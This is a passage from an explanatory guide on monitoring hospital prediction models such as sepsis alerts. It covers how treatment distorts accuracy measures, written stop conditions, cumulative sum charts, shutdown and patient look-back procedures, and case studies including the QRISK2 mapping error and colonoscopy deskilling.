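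### Modelling the treatment

Statistical methods can estimate the untreated risk without withholding treatment, if the records are good enough. Suppose that 50 of the flagged patients look ill and would have a 40% risk of sepsis without treatment, while the other 50 look well and would have a 20% risk, for an average of 30%. Doctors treat 45 of the patients who look ill and 25 of those who look well. Of the 30 untreated patients, seven (23%) develop sepsis. An analyst who looked only at the overall rate in this group would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk, because doctors mostly left the safer patients untreated.

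If the record includes how ill each patient looked, the analyst can calculate the risk separately for each group, weight the two equally and get back to 30%. But the figure for patients who look ill then depends on just five people, and if doctors had treated all 50 patients in that group, no calculation could recover it. Chislett and colleagues doubt that most hospitals can do this. Clinicians use a score together with everything else they know, and the record rarely shows which treatments the score prompted.

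### Causal monitoring

Feng and colleagues' 2022 method asks for less. It follows only untreated patients and looks for a change in how their outcomes relate to the scores. The software keeps a running total of the gaps between expected and observed outcomes and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. They show that this is valid under either of two conditions:

- the records include everything that affects both the decision to treat and the patient's risk;
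- unrecorded reasons for treating do bias the figures, but by the same amount all the time.

In the last example, the 23% is about seven points too low. That error will stay the same if doctors keep choosing patients in the same way, so a rise to 33% would correctly show that the untreated risk had gone up by ten points. The comparison is no longer reliable if doctors start to distrust the model and choose differently. In a simulation where doctors' habits changed at the same time as the risks, the method's power fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues think such a simultaneous change is unlikely, since clinicians would have to know exactly when the model began to fail.

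Faults can also take longer to detect when doctors trust the model too much. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. A fault that mainly affected high-risk patients took much longer to detect because so few of them remained untreated. A committee that expects the model to fail among high-risk patients would therefore do better to withhold some alerts.

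Feng and colleagues also tested the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They counted patients who got at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. Monitoring began in December 2019, the running total started to climb in May 2020, and the alarm came late that year. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so somebody would still have had to find the cause of the alarm. The model was not in use when these patients had surgery, so the test shows that the method can detect a change in real records but not how well it works when doctors respond to alerts.

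A hospital also has to decide which measure to monitor. Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper gives the example of a model that predicts unplanned readmissions, where a high score may lead to an early follow-up appointment. The high scorers who get no appointment tend to be those at lowest risk, which makes the PPV look too low. The low scorers who get no appointment are also at lower risk than the average low scorer, so the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, looks too high.

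An analyst can judge accuracy by three standards: average predictive values, predictive values within chosen subgroups, and a rule that predictions must not be too extreme for any kind of patient. The strictest standard can give the earliest alarm, but that alarm may concern only a tiny group or a fault that was there from the start. Each standard can use either ordinary records or data from patients the hospital has randomly assigned to treatment. Using ordinary records doesn't affect any patient's care, but the analyst has to correct for the doctors' treatment choices.

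Other methods try to identify the cause of a change directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review of performative prediction, lists one called CB-PDD, which tests whether the model or something outside it caused a shift in the data.

For a hospital with one analyst, the silent trial is the easiest source of outcomes that no alert has altered. The analyst should keep those records as a baseline, though they become less useful as patients and care change. If the scores later seem too high, the hospital should first withhold alerts for patients with scores near the threshold for a few months, and lower the scores only if those patients also do better than predicted.

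## Setting the conditions for switching the model off

In the white-cell example, the alerts ran for another 33 days after the analyst noticed the fall in sensitivity, and about 11 more people went without a warning in that time. A stop condition is a rule, written before the model goes live, that specifies which observation will lead the hospital to restrict the model or switch it off, and who will do it.

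### What a stop condition contains

A complete stop condition has eight parts: a measure, a limit, a time window, a minimum number of cases, an action, a named decision-maker, a deadline, and a default for when data are missing. If the committee writes only that it will suspend the model if performance deteriorates significantly, and sensitivity then falls from 60% to 48% one month, some members will call the fall significant, others will attribute it to chance, and nobody will have a duty to act.

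The minimum number of cases reduces the risk of switching off a sound model because of a few chance misses. A model that misses 40% of sepsis patients will miss at least three of the next five about 32% of the time, so a rule that could fire after five cases would soon switch it off.

The decider should be one person, identified by job title, with a deputy for nights and weekends. A committee that meets every three months can't decide within a day. The doctor who persuaded the hospital to buy the model is a poor choice, because she would have to overrule her own recommendation. If the decider has done nothing by the deadline, the IT department should carry out the action anyway.

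The stop condition should treat a missing monitoring report as a breach of the limit. If the program that counts blank fields stops running, no alarms appear, just as when blank fields are within the limit. A single software change can break both the model's data feed and the report on it.

### Four levels of action

| Action | What the hospital does | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Keeps the alerts on while an analyst looks for the cause | The evidence is weak or has an innocent explanation |
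| Restrict | Turns off alerts for some wards or patients, or adds manual screening | The fault affects a group that staff can identify |
| Return to silent running | Keeps logging the scores but hides them from clinicians | A fault is likely and nobody has found its cause |
| Stop | Ends the scoring altogether | Scores reach the wrong patients or feed another system |

A committee whose only option was to switch the model off completely would wait until the evidence was overwhelming. An investigation takes an analyst a few days, so the hospital can start one on slight evidence.

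If the hospital runs the model silently instead of stopping it completely, the analyst can keep collecting scores while outcomes are unaffected by alerts, as they were in the original silent trial. If the alarm was false, the hospital can find that out and restore the alerts.

### Three sample conditions

The invented hospital might write one condition for inputs, one for outcomes and one for a single grave event.

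| | Inputs | Outcomes | Grave event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of scored patients with no white-cell count | Missed sepsis cases on a cumulative sum chart (explained below) | Serious harm after the model used another patient's data, or after a doctor withheld treatment because of a low score |
| Limit | More than 30%, against a normal 10% | A total of 3, then a total of 4 | One event |
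| Time window | 24 hours | Continuous | Any time after go-live |
| Minimum number | 20 scored patients | 10 sepsis cases | One patient |
| Action | Restrict: screen patients without a count by hand. Return to silent running if the fault lasts a week | At 3, investigate and add manual screening. At 4, return to silent running unless the investigation has ruled out a fault | Stop on every ward |
| Decider | Clinical informatics lead on call | Medical director | Senior doctor on duty |
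| Deadline | 4 hours | 3 working days | 1 hour |
| If data are missing | No daily report by noon counts as a breach | No new outcome labels for 30 days counts as a total of 3 | If the patient's log is missing, assume that the model contributed |

Ten or more of a day's 33 patients would lack a white-cell count by chance about once in two and a half years, so the input condition would cause few false alarms. If this condition had been in place when the laboratory changed its code, nurses would have started screening every patient by hand within a day or two, instead of relying on the faulty alerts for five months.

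Meeting the outcome condition leads first to an investigation, because effective alerts can also trigger it. In the earlier example, alerts that prevented sepsis lowered measured sensitivity by 15 points, the same drop as a fault that takes it from 60% to 45%. The analyst should therefore begin by comparing flagged and unflagged patients.

A death after a missed sepsis case does not count as a grave event under these rules. A sound model at this hospital misses 16 patients a month. If one in ten of them dies, a rule that stopped the model after one such death would probably stop a sound model in the first month. A single event is strong evidence only if a sound model would almost never cause it, and a score based on another patient's blood results meets that test. An accurate model can still lead a doctor to withhold treatment, but then staff are using the score in a way the committee never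 approved.

### Why the committee fixes the conditions before go-live

Once a model is running, the hospital has paid for it and trained its nurses, and the people who chose it have a reputation to protect. A committee that sees a sensitivity of 45% can then find reasons to accept it, or switch to a definition of sepsis under which the model scores better. During the three weeks that the invented hospital's committee spends arguing, about four more patients go without a warning.

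A hospital knows its risk of a false alarm only if it chose the limit and the schedule of checks before seeing the data. Dolin and colleagues reserve the term "statistically valid" for monitoring methods with explicit guarantees on error rates. They propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital tolerates, and finally which patients are affected. The tolerated fall should depend on what matters clinically, so doctors need to help set it.

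The silent trial is a good time to test draft conditions. If the input condition fires four times in three months on a data feed that has nothing wrong with it, the limit is too tight.

The committee can change a condition after the model goes live, but it should record the reason and apply the new version only to later patients. This prevents anyone from cancelling a breach by raising the limit afterwards.

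### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

A hospital that tests a sound model once at the 5% level has a 5% risk of a false alarm. If it tests the accumulating results five times at that level, the risk rises to about 14%. This is lower than the roughly 23% for five independent tests because each test includes the patients from the earlier ones. The risk rises with each further test, so a hospital that keeps testing this way indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm even if the model is sound.

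Clinical trials face the same problem, because a safety board looks at the results several times during the trial. Trials use group-sequential limits, which set a threshold stricter than 5% for each look so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. With five looks, Pocock limits use a threshold of about 1.6% every time. O'Brien–Fleming limits start with an extremely strict threshold and loosen it to close to 5% by the last look.

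The table applies both of them to the invented hospital, with a check after every 40 cases. It shows roughly how low the measured sensitivity must be to raise an alarm if the expected sensitivity is 60%.

| Method | First look (40 cases) | Third look (120 cases) | Fifth look (200 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at every look | 45% | 51% | 53% |
| Pocock | 41% | 49% | 52% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 25% | 48% | 53% |

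O'Brien–Fleming limits suit a trial whose organisers don't want an early fluke to end it, but they are a poor choice for a hospital because the model's sensitivity could fall to 30% in the first month without triggering an alarm. With Pocock limits, that fall would trigger an alarm.

Both methods are slow to detect a fault that starts late because they pool all cases since the beginning. Suppose the model catches 60% of cases for three months, then a fault lowers this to 45% for two months. Sensitivity over all 200 cases is 54%, which is above every limit in the last column. A trial also has a planned end, while a hospital may run a model for years.

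### A cumulative sum chart for the invented hospital

A cumulative sum chart has no planned end and gives little weight to a long good record. The analyst first chooses an acceptable miss rate, here 40%, and an unacceptable one, here 55%. The chart starts at zero and changes with each confirmed sepsis case:

- a miss adds ln(0.55 ÷ 0.40) = 0.318;
- a catch subtracts 0.288, because ln(0.45 ÷ 0.60) = −0.288;
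- the total never goes below zero.

Each step is the logarithm of the ratio of that result's probability at the unacceptable rate to its probability at the acceptable rate. Seven cases might go as follows.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss | Catch | Catch | Catch |
| Total | 0.318 | 0.636 | 0.348 | 0.666 | 0.378 | 0.090 | 0 |

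The last catch would have taken the total to −0.198, so the analyst sets it to zero.

If the model misses 40% of cases, each case lowers the total by 0.045 on average, and the chart stays near zero. If it misses 55%, each case raises the total by about 0.046 on average, and the chart climbs. Without the floor at zero, 200 cases at the acceptable 40% rate would take the total to about −9. If a new fault then raised the miss rate to 55%, the total would take about 260 cases to reach 3.

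The committee sets the limit at which the chart raises an alarm. With a higher limit, the chart raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real fault.

| | Limit of 3 | Limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for an alarm if the miss rate is 55% | 45 cases (1.1 months) | 66 cases (1.7 months) |
| Extra missed patients in that time | 7 | 10 |
| Average time between false alarms if the miss rate is 40% | 356 cases (9 months) | 1,100 cases (27 months) |

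These figures are approximate averages. The formula assumes that the total lands exactly on the limit, but the total usually goes slightly past it, so the real waits are somewhat longer in both directions. Individual waits also vary, and one fault may take half as long to detect as another of the same size. Before the committee fixes the limit, the analyst should simulate the chart a few thousand times with the hospital's own rates.

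The fixed-sample test described earlier needs 85 cases to detect the same fall in sensitivity. The chart is faster with either limit, partly because it accepts more false alarms. Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the miss rate rises only to 47.5%, the average case hardly changes the total, which then takes about 98 cases to reach 3 through chance variation.

A committee that would tolerate one avoidable death could allow about ten extra missed patients, a number the invented hospital reaches in 1.7 months. With a chart limit of 3 and half a month of label lag, the alarm comes after about 1.6 months, leaving a day or so to act. The real wait is somewhat longer, so even this chart may not keep the harm within what the committee would tolerate. The input condition therefore has to catch whatever faults it can.

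Small hospitals depend on input conditions even more. With eight sepsis cases a month, 45 cases take more than five months to collect.

At a limit of 3, a sound model triggers about 1.3 false alarms a year. This is tolerable if each alarm leads to a few days of chart review and extra screening, but not if each one switches off a useful model. The sample condition therefore calls for a milder action at 3 than at 4.

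### Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts

The University of Michigan paused its Epic Sepsis Model alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported too many alerts, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. That study later compared alerts at Michigan and other hospitals in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The total number of alerts a day rose by 43% across the 24 hospitals, Jercich reports in *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*.

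Michigan acted on complaints from staff, which come much sooner than evidence that accuracy has fallen. But a rise in alerts does not prove that a model has become less accurate. More than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were in danger. According to the study, even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

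Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, he calls for clinical AI governance that sets standards to suit local constraints. A hospital can turn that limit into a stop condition. If a hypothetical hospital's response team can see 130 flagged patients a month, more than 130 alerts would be a breach, and a 43% rise from 100 alerts to 143 would exceed the limit. The hospital could then raise the alert threshold temporarily, which would reduce the workload and keep the alerts for the patients with the highest scores.

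Michigan's pause probably deprived few patients of an early warning. Researchers who tested the model at the same hospital found that, before staff had begun to act, it ranked patients no better than chance. Pausing a model that works well would deprive more patients of a warning.

### AEGIS, a framework with preset rules

Researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden have written preset rules of this kind into software. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from March, describes a framework for manufacturers whose models are retrained on new data. Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the study on 13 October 2026 and that AEGIS supports decisions but is not an approval authority.

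Each time new data arrive, AEGIS produces two separate results. One is a decision on the newly retrained version: approval, conditional approval, clinical review or rejection. The other is an alarm if the version already in use seems to be at risk. In the sepsis example, any of three findings raises the alarm:

- sensitivity on the new patients is below 65%;
- sensitivity is two to three points or more below the version's approved result;
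- more than 90% of 34 key inputs have changed.

The researchers tested this on public records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital. The first six rounds used ordinary data and caused no alarm. For several later rounds, they mixed in patients from a second hospital or damaged the data on purpose. In the last round, they added 25,000 records with 80% of the positive sepsis labels reversed and the inputs distorted. The retrained version's sensitivity fell to 43%. AEGIS rejected that version and also raised an alarm for the one in use.

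A hospital should plan for the possibility that the running model is unsafe and no good replacement exists. The vendor may offer to fix a problem in its next update, but the hospital has to judge the current version without waiting for that update. It also needs a fallback that does not depend on the vendor.

The experiment tests whether the rules produce the intended decisions, not whether they protect patients. Nobody used the models in care, and the artificial faults were extreme. In one round, the new version's sensitivity was 2.6 points below the fixed reference. The limit was 1.5 points, so the version should have gone to clinical review, but the preprint lists it as approved. In the previous round, a version 2.1 points below the reference had gone to review. The rules also have a gap, because a change in 30% to 70% of the inputs leads to closer monitoring and a change in more than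 90% raises an alarm, but a change in 80% does neither. A committee can find such gaps before go-live by running invented results through its own conditions.

A hospital can't copy the limits unchanged either. Afdideh and colleagues call their values illustrative, and they recommend confidence intervals instead of simple cut-offs for samples smaller than about 500. With 40 sepsis cases a month, a sound model with a true sensitivity of 60% would, by chance, have a measured sensitivity of 57% or lower in about three months out of ten.

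### When weak evidence justifies stopping

By the time a fixed-sample test has enough cases to detect the fault, about 13 extra patients have gone without a warning. The precautionary argument is that a hospital should act sooner, on weaker evidence, when the harm cannot be undone.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this idea in 1974 for the choice between developing wild land and preserving it. Because developed land is hard to restore, preserving land for now lets people decide later, when they know more about its value. Keeping the choice open therefore has a value of its own, known as option value, and waiting can be the better decision even if development looks slightly better on today's information.

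The argument suits AI that clears mammograms without a second reader. Suppose a service screens 500 women a week and estimates a 10% chance that an update has made its AI miss a third of cancers. At nine cancers per 1,000 women, a faulty AI would wrongly clear one or two women a week, and some of those errors might stay hidden for years. If the service holds the results for a week while radiologists read the images, and the AI proves sound, it has lost little beyond a longer wait for 500 women and more work for the radiologists. Many committees would accept that delay and extra work for a 10% chance of a fault.

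Switching off a sepsis model can also cause irreversible harm. Suppose the invented hospital's fallback is manual screening by nurses, which catches 20 of the 40 cases a month. A sound model catches 24 and a faulty one catches 18, so going back to manual screening misses four more cases a month if the model is sound and catches two more if it is faulty. If the committee counts only these cases, it should switch only when the chance of a fault is above two-thirds. If there is no fallback, even the faulty model's 18 warnings may be better than none, unless its false alerts or false reassurance do more harm than the warnings prevent.

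Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also applies less well to sepsis because running the model this week does not commit the hospital to running it next week. Since both running the model and switching it off can lead to irreversible harm, the committee has to compare the size and likelihood of each harm.

An alarm from the chart may not pass the two-thirds mark. Suppose a serious fault occurs once every two years, which is only a guess. With a limit of 3, the hospital would have about 1.3 false alarms and 0.5 real ones a year, so about 27% of its alarms would be real. With a limit of 4, about 53% would be. The sample condition therefore requires an investigation before the alerts are silenced.

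The hospital can avoid much of the dilemma by adding manual screening while the alerts continue. Nurses would then act on a warning from either source, and a false alarm would mainly take up their time. They can't keep doing both for long, so the investigation still needs a deadline.

### The Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

A 2026 study of Epic's Deterioration Index, which warns staff that an inpatient is getting worse, gives some idea of what could be lost by stopping a useful system. RWJBarnabas Health introduced the index at 11 hospitals. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 variables. If the score is above 60, the software notifies the rapid response team on their phones, unless the patient is already in intensive care or receiving comfort care, or has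 had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

The study covered 23,132 patients. Among those with a score above 60, the in-hospital death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the model was introduced. The rapid response team assessed 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, without a surge in transfers to intensive care.

If the system caused the whole fall in mortality, it prevented 45 deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients. After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower, which corresponds to a fall in mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000. The smaller reduction after adjustment suggests that the later patients were at somewhat lower risk to begin with.

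Pennic writes that the study "proved" the system reduced deaths, but the study is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the same period could explain the result, and it adjusts only for risks that staff recorded. Some of the 31 variables are nursing assessments, so a change in how nurses recorded them could also have moved less ill patients above 60. The death rate in that group would then fall even if no lives were saved.

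In Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the researchers more cautiously credit a combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications. A committee therefore can't use the study to estimate how many more patients would die if it switched off the score but kept the trained staff and the response team.

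*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* examined the same index in four general medical units at one academic hospital. Its regression discontinuity design was stronger for showing cause and effect because it compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who should be alike in most other ways. Alerts led to fewer escalations in care, such as calls to the rapid response team and transfers to intensive care. This is good evidence that the alerts changed care, but only for patients near the threshold at that hospital.

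That study counted fewer calls to the response team as a benefit, while the RWJBarnabas researchers wanted the team to see more patients. A stop condition based on the number of calls could therefore be met because the alerts were working. The committee has to choose a different measure or decide in advance whether its own alerts should raise or lower the number of calls.

The best evidence that switching a model off can lead to deaths comes from a different warning system, which uses nurses' documentation. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. But according to the same article, early warning systems based on physiological measurements have had mixed results, so a committee can't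 assume that its own product saves lives.

Before stopping a deterioration alert, the committee should take seriously the harm a needless stop could do, while recognizing that the size of that harm is uncertain. Suppose a hospital has 100 high-risk patients a month. If the alerts caused all of the adjusted fall in mortality at RWJBarnabas, a month without them would lead to about three more deaths. If training and the response team caused it, a month without alerts might lead to none. Given this uncertainty, the hospital should keep the alerts on while it investigates a modest drop in accuracy, but stop them at once for a fault such as scores based on another patient's data.

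## Switching the model off and tracing affected patients

A stop order ends the alerts, but patients who already have a wrong score in their records may still be getting the wrong care. The hospital needs a written procedure for switching the model off and tracing these patients. Staff should rehearse it before the model goes live, because the order may come at night, when the people who set up the model are at home.

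### The shutdown procedure

The invented hospital might give each step to a named post, with a deadline counted from the stop order.

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the model or go back to an earlier version | IT engineer on call | 1 hour |
| Start the fallback procedure | Nurse in charge of each ward | The moment the alerts stop |
| Tell clinicians | Senior doctor on duty | The moment the alerts stop |
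| Preserve the logs | Analyst, or the engineer at night | Before anyone repairs the fault |
| Report to the vendor and the regulator | Patient-safety lead | Next working day, or sooner if the law requires it |
| Trace affected patients | Patient-safety lead and analyst | Current inpatients in 1 day, everyone else in 1 month |
| Set terms for restarting | Committee | 2 weeks |

Restoring an earlier version of the model helps only if an update introduced the fault. In the white-cell example, every version would look for the laboratory's old code, so the engineer has to disable the model. She also has to find everywhere the score is shown or used, including dashboards, phones and other software.

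Ward staff need to know at once that the model is off, because a screen without alerts looks the same when nobody has sepsis. If the alerts stop at 2 pm and nurses don't hear about it until 8 am the next day, they will have been falsely reassured for 18 hours. The message should give the date the fault began, whether the scores were too high or too low, and what to do about current patients. A notice saying only that the model is "unavailable" would not prompt staff to reassess a patient who scored 8% that morning.

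The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. A points score based on vital signs would still work without the white-cell counts, but a second model that uses the same laboratory feed might not.

Repairing the link before copying the logs may destroy the evidence of what the model received. The report to the vendor should include the version, the first known date of the fault and a few anonymised examples, so that the vendor can check other hospitals for the same fault.

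### The QRISK2 error

QRISK2, the ten-year heart-risk calculator, helps British GPs decide whom to offer statins. A company called ClinRisk developed it, and another company, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a record system that about 2,600 practices were using in 2016.

The fault lay in the data mapping, not in the risk equation. According to Digital Health News' *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said the tool lacked some clinical codes even before its integration. Errors in translating QRISK2's codes into the different set used by SystmOne then made the problem worse. If a missing code stood for diabetes, for example, the calculator would treat a patient with diabetes as if she did not have it, and her score would be too low. A code translated into the wrong condition could make a score too high.

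Geddes, then NHS England's head of primary care commissioning, explains in a letter to practices, *In full*, that the error arose when SystmOne filled in the calculator from the patient's record or used the scores to search for patients. Doctors who cleared the form and typed in the details got the right answer, as did anyone who used the online version. Testing the equation on research data could not have revealed the fault.

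| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2009 | The first faulty scores appear |
| April 2016 | TPP identifies the mapping errors |
| 26 April 2016 | The regulator learns of them |
| 29 April 2016 | GPs receive a warning and the first lists of patients |
| 11 May 2016 | The regulator writes to practices |
| May 2016 | TPP disables the calculator |
| 9 June 2016 | The regulator announces that TPP has fixed it, and TPP sends practices full lists |
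| 16 and 29 June 2016 | Practices with other record systems learn which of their patients had come from a SystmOne practice |
| 31 October 2017 | Deadline for practices to start any treatment that patients need |

### Why about seven years passed

In their public statements from 2016, the regulator and TPP do not explain how TPP found the error or why nobody found it sooner. But several features of the fault would have made it hard to notice. Geddes reports that the average gap between the old and new scores was relatively small, and a doctor has no reason to question a score of 9% that should be 11%. An average practice had about 100 affected patients over seven years, or roughly 14 a year among several doctors. Some scores were too high and others too low, so a practice's average would have changed little.

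Comparing SystmOne's scores with the online calculator's could have exposed the fault without any outcome data. If one score in 20 was wrong, a tester who entered 50 patients' details into the calculator would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one mismatch. A hospital can run the same check on its own models before go-live and after every change to its codes.

### From the first warning to the switch-off

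Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016) reports that TPP first told the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the NHS's data body. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) heard on 26 April and wrote to practices 15 days later. If the 260,000 to 270,000 affected patients were spread evenly over seven years, about 100 a day would have got a wrong score, which would mean about 1,500 more during those 15 days.

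The delay may have been much longer. GP leaders said pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP withdrew the tool, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. This is hard to reconcile with TPP identifying the problem in April, unless the earlier messages concerned a smaller fault. The MHRA said it would investigate whether the tool should have stayed active for so long. TPP disabled it on the MHRA's orders, with a message directing doctors to the online version.

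Disabling the tool at the first credible warning would have been better than showing a pop-up. Doctors could have used the online calculator, which applied the same equation without the faulty mapping and would have taken only a few minutes of typing per patient. A pop-up leaves the doctor with a number that might be too high or too low and no way to correct it. The decision is harder with a sepsis model, because the fallback may catch fewer patients.

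### How the lists reached practices

Pulse reported at the time that the first lists named about 20 patients per GP partner and went back only to October 2015. They therefore covered about seven months of a fault that had lasted seven years. TPP sent full lists on 9 June, and HSCIC traced patients who had since moved to a practice with another record system.

An NHS England director warned that about half of the 2,500 practices had not opened their lists, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. For a patient who should have been on a statin, the harm continued after TPP disabled the calculator, until someone at her practice saw her name on the list and acted.

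NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) later offered practices £6.50 per affected patient, paid for by TPP. Practices had to review the records and claim by 31 May 2017, then declare that any necessary treatment had begun by 31 October, almost 17 months after the fix. If every practice had claimed, the total would have been about £1.7 million. A hospital running its own look-back should record who has opened each list and telephone those who haven't within a week.

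### Which harms practices could still put right

NHS England asked practices to review four groups, in this order.

| Patients | Original score | New score | What the practice could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not on a statin | Below 20% | 20% or more, or a condition that calls for a statin anyway | Offer a statin |
| Not on a statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% | Discuss lifestyle and offer a statin |
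| On a statin | 10% or more | Below 10% | Discuss whether to stop |
| High blood pressure, not on tablets for it | Below 20% | 20% or more | Offer treatment |

The third group could not get a clear answer because a statin lowers cholesterol, which lowers the score, and nobody could know what a patient's risk would have been without the drug. In advice attached to Geddes's letter, Matt Kearney and Huon Gray, two of NHS England's clinical directors, suggested explaining this to patients and letting them choose whether to stay on the statin or try a period without it. Those who stopped could have a new score every year.

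The groups covered only people whose current treatment might be wrong, which left out some patients the error had already harmed. For example, a man whose score was too low, and who then had a stroke and now takes a statin and blood-pressure tablets, would be in none of the groups. Grant Ingrams, a GP leader, raised such cases with Pulse, along with patients who had side effects from a statin they did not need.

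The MHRA (2016) judged the overall risk to the affected patients to be low. That is plausible, because a wrong score mattered mainly if it moved the patient across a treatment threshold, and TPP expected this for only a "handful" at each practice. Five per practice would be 13,000 people. If half of them had a true risk of 12% and missed out on a statin, the error would have caused about 20 heart attacks or strokes a year, based on the earlier estimate of three avoidable ones a year per 1,000 such patients. That is far fewer than the 44,000 a year that wider use of statins could prevent in England, according to modelling that Kearney and Gray cited from NICE, the national guidelines body. But the MHRA gave its view before most practices had reviewed their patients, so its judgment was a forecast.

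### What a look-back needs

The new QRISK2 scores used each patient's latest data, which was right for choosing treatment but made the effect of the error hard to isolate. For example, two women might both have scored 9% in 2011 and 15% in 2016. The first woman's 2011 score was correct, and her risk rose because she grew older. The second woman's 2011 score should have been 13%, so from 2014, when the treatment threshold fell from 20% to 10%, she should have been offered a statin but was not. The two would look identical on the practice's list, and the practice would have to run the corrected calculator on their 2011 data to tell them apart.

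A hospital needs four kinds of record to trace harm.

| Record | What it shows | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The score and its time | What staff could have seen | Nobody can tell whose score was wrong |
| The inputs as the model received them | What the score should have been | Nobody can separate the fault from the model's ordinary errors |
| The model version and threshold | Which patients the fault could have reached | The search has to cover everyone |
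| The action taken | Whether the score changed the patient's care | A wrong score cannot be linked to an injury |

In the white-cell example, the model ran with the fault for 155 days and missed about 100 patients with sepsis. Without the fault, it would still have missed about half of them. The analyst can rerun the model on the logged inputs with the correct white-cell counts and identify the 50 or so patients it would have flagged. Clinicians then read those patients' charts to see when treatment began. If 60% got antibiotics promptly, as among the patients the Epic model missed in the 2021 Michigan study, about 20 had a delay that the fault may have caused.

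Without the logged inputs, the hospital would know only that the software had failed about half of its 100 missed patients. It could not tell a particular family whether their relative was one of them. The hospital may not be able to reconstruct the inputs from the medical record, because the record shows what the laboratory found but not what reached the model or when.

The search has to start from the day the fault began. If the invented hospital looked back only to 1 July, when its analyst noticed the problem, it would find about 11 of the 50 patients. If nobody knows when the fault began, the analyst should rescore stored inputs from earlier and earlier months until the corrected scores match the originals.

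Patients should hear about the error even when nothing more can be done for them. NHS England's clinical directors advised GPs to tell everyone whose score had a clinically significant error how it had happened, what it meant for their care and what they could do about it.

### When staff have lost practice at working without the model

A fallback that worked before go-live may work less well after a year of alerts. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting polyps and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) compared colonoscopies done there without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

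The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The 95% interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a summary for the American College of Gastroenterology, that all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

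Lost skill probably doesn't explain the whole drop in detection. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that tired or hurried doctors could have found fewer adenomas. He also questions whether people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Zhou points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

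Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may overstate the benefit of AI if doctors in the comparison group have become worse without it. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

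A newer and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the uncertainty interval also includes a fall to about 23%.

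The Polish study measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian study measured doctors who had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If a hospital switches a model off without warning, the Polish result is closer to what it would see in the first days, and the Norwegian result to the following months. Neither study is about sepsis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

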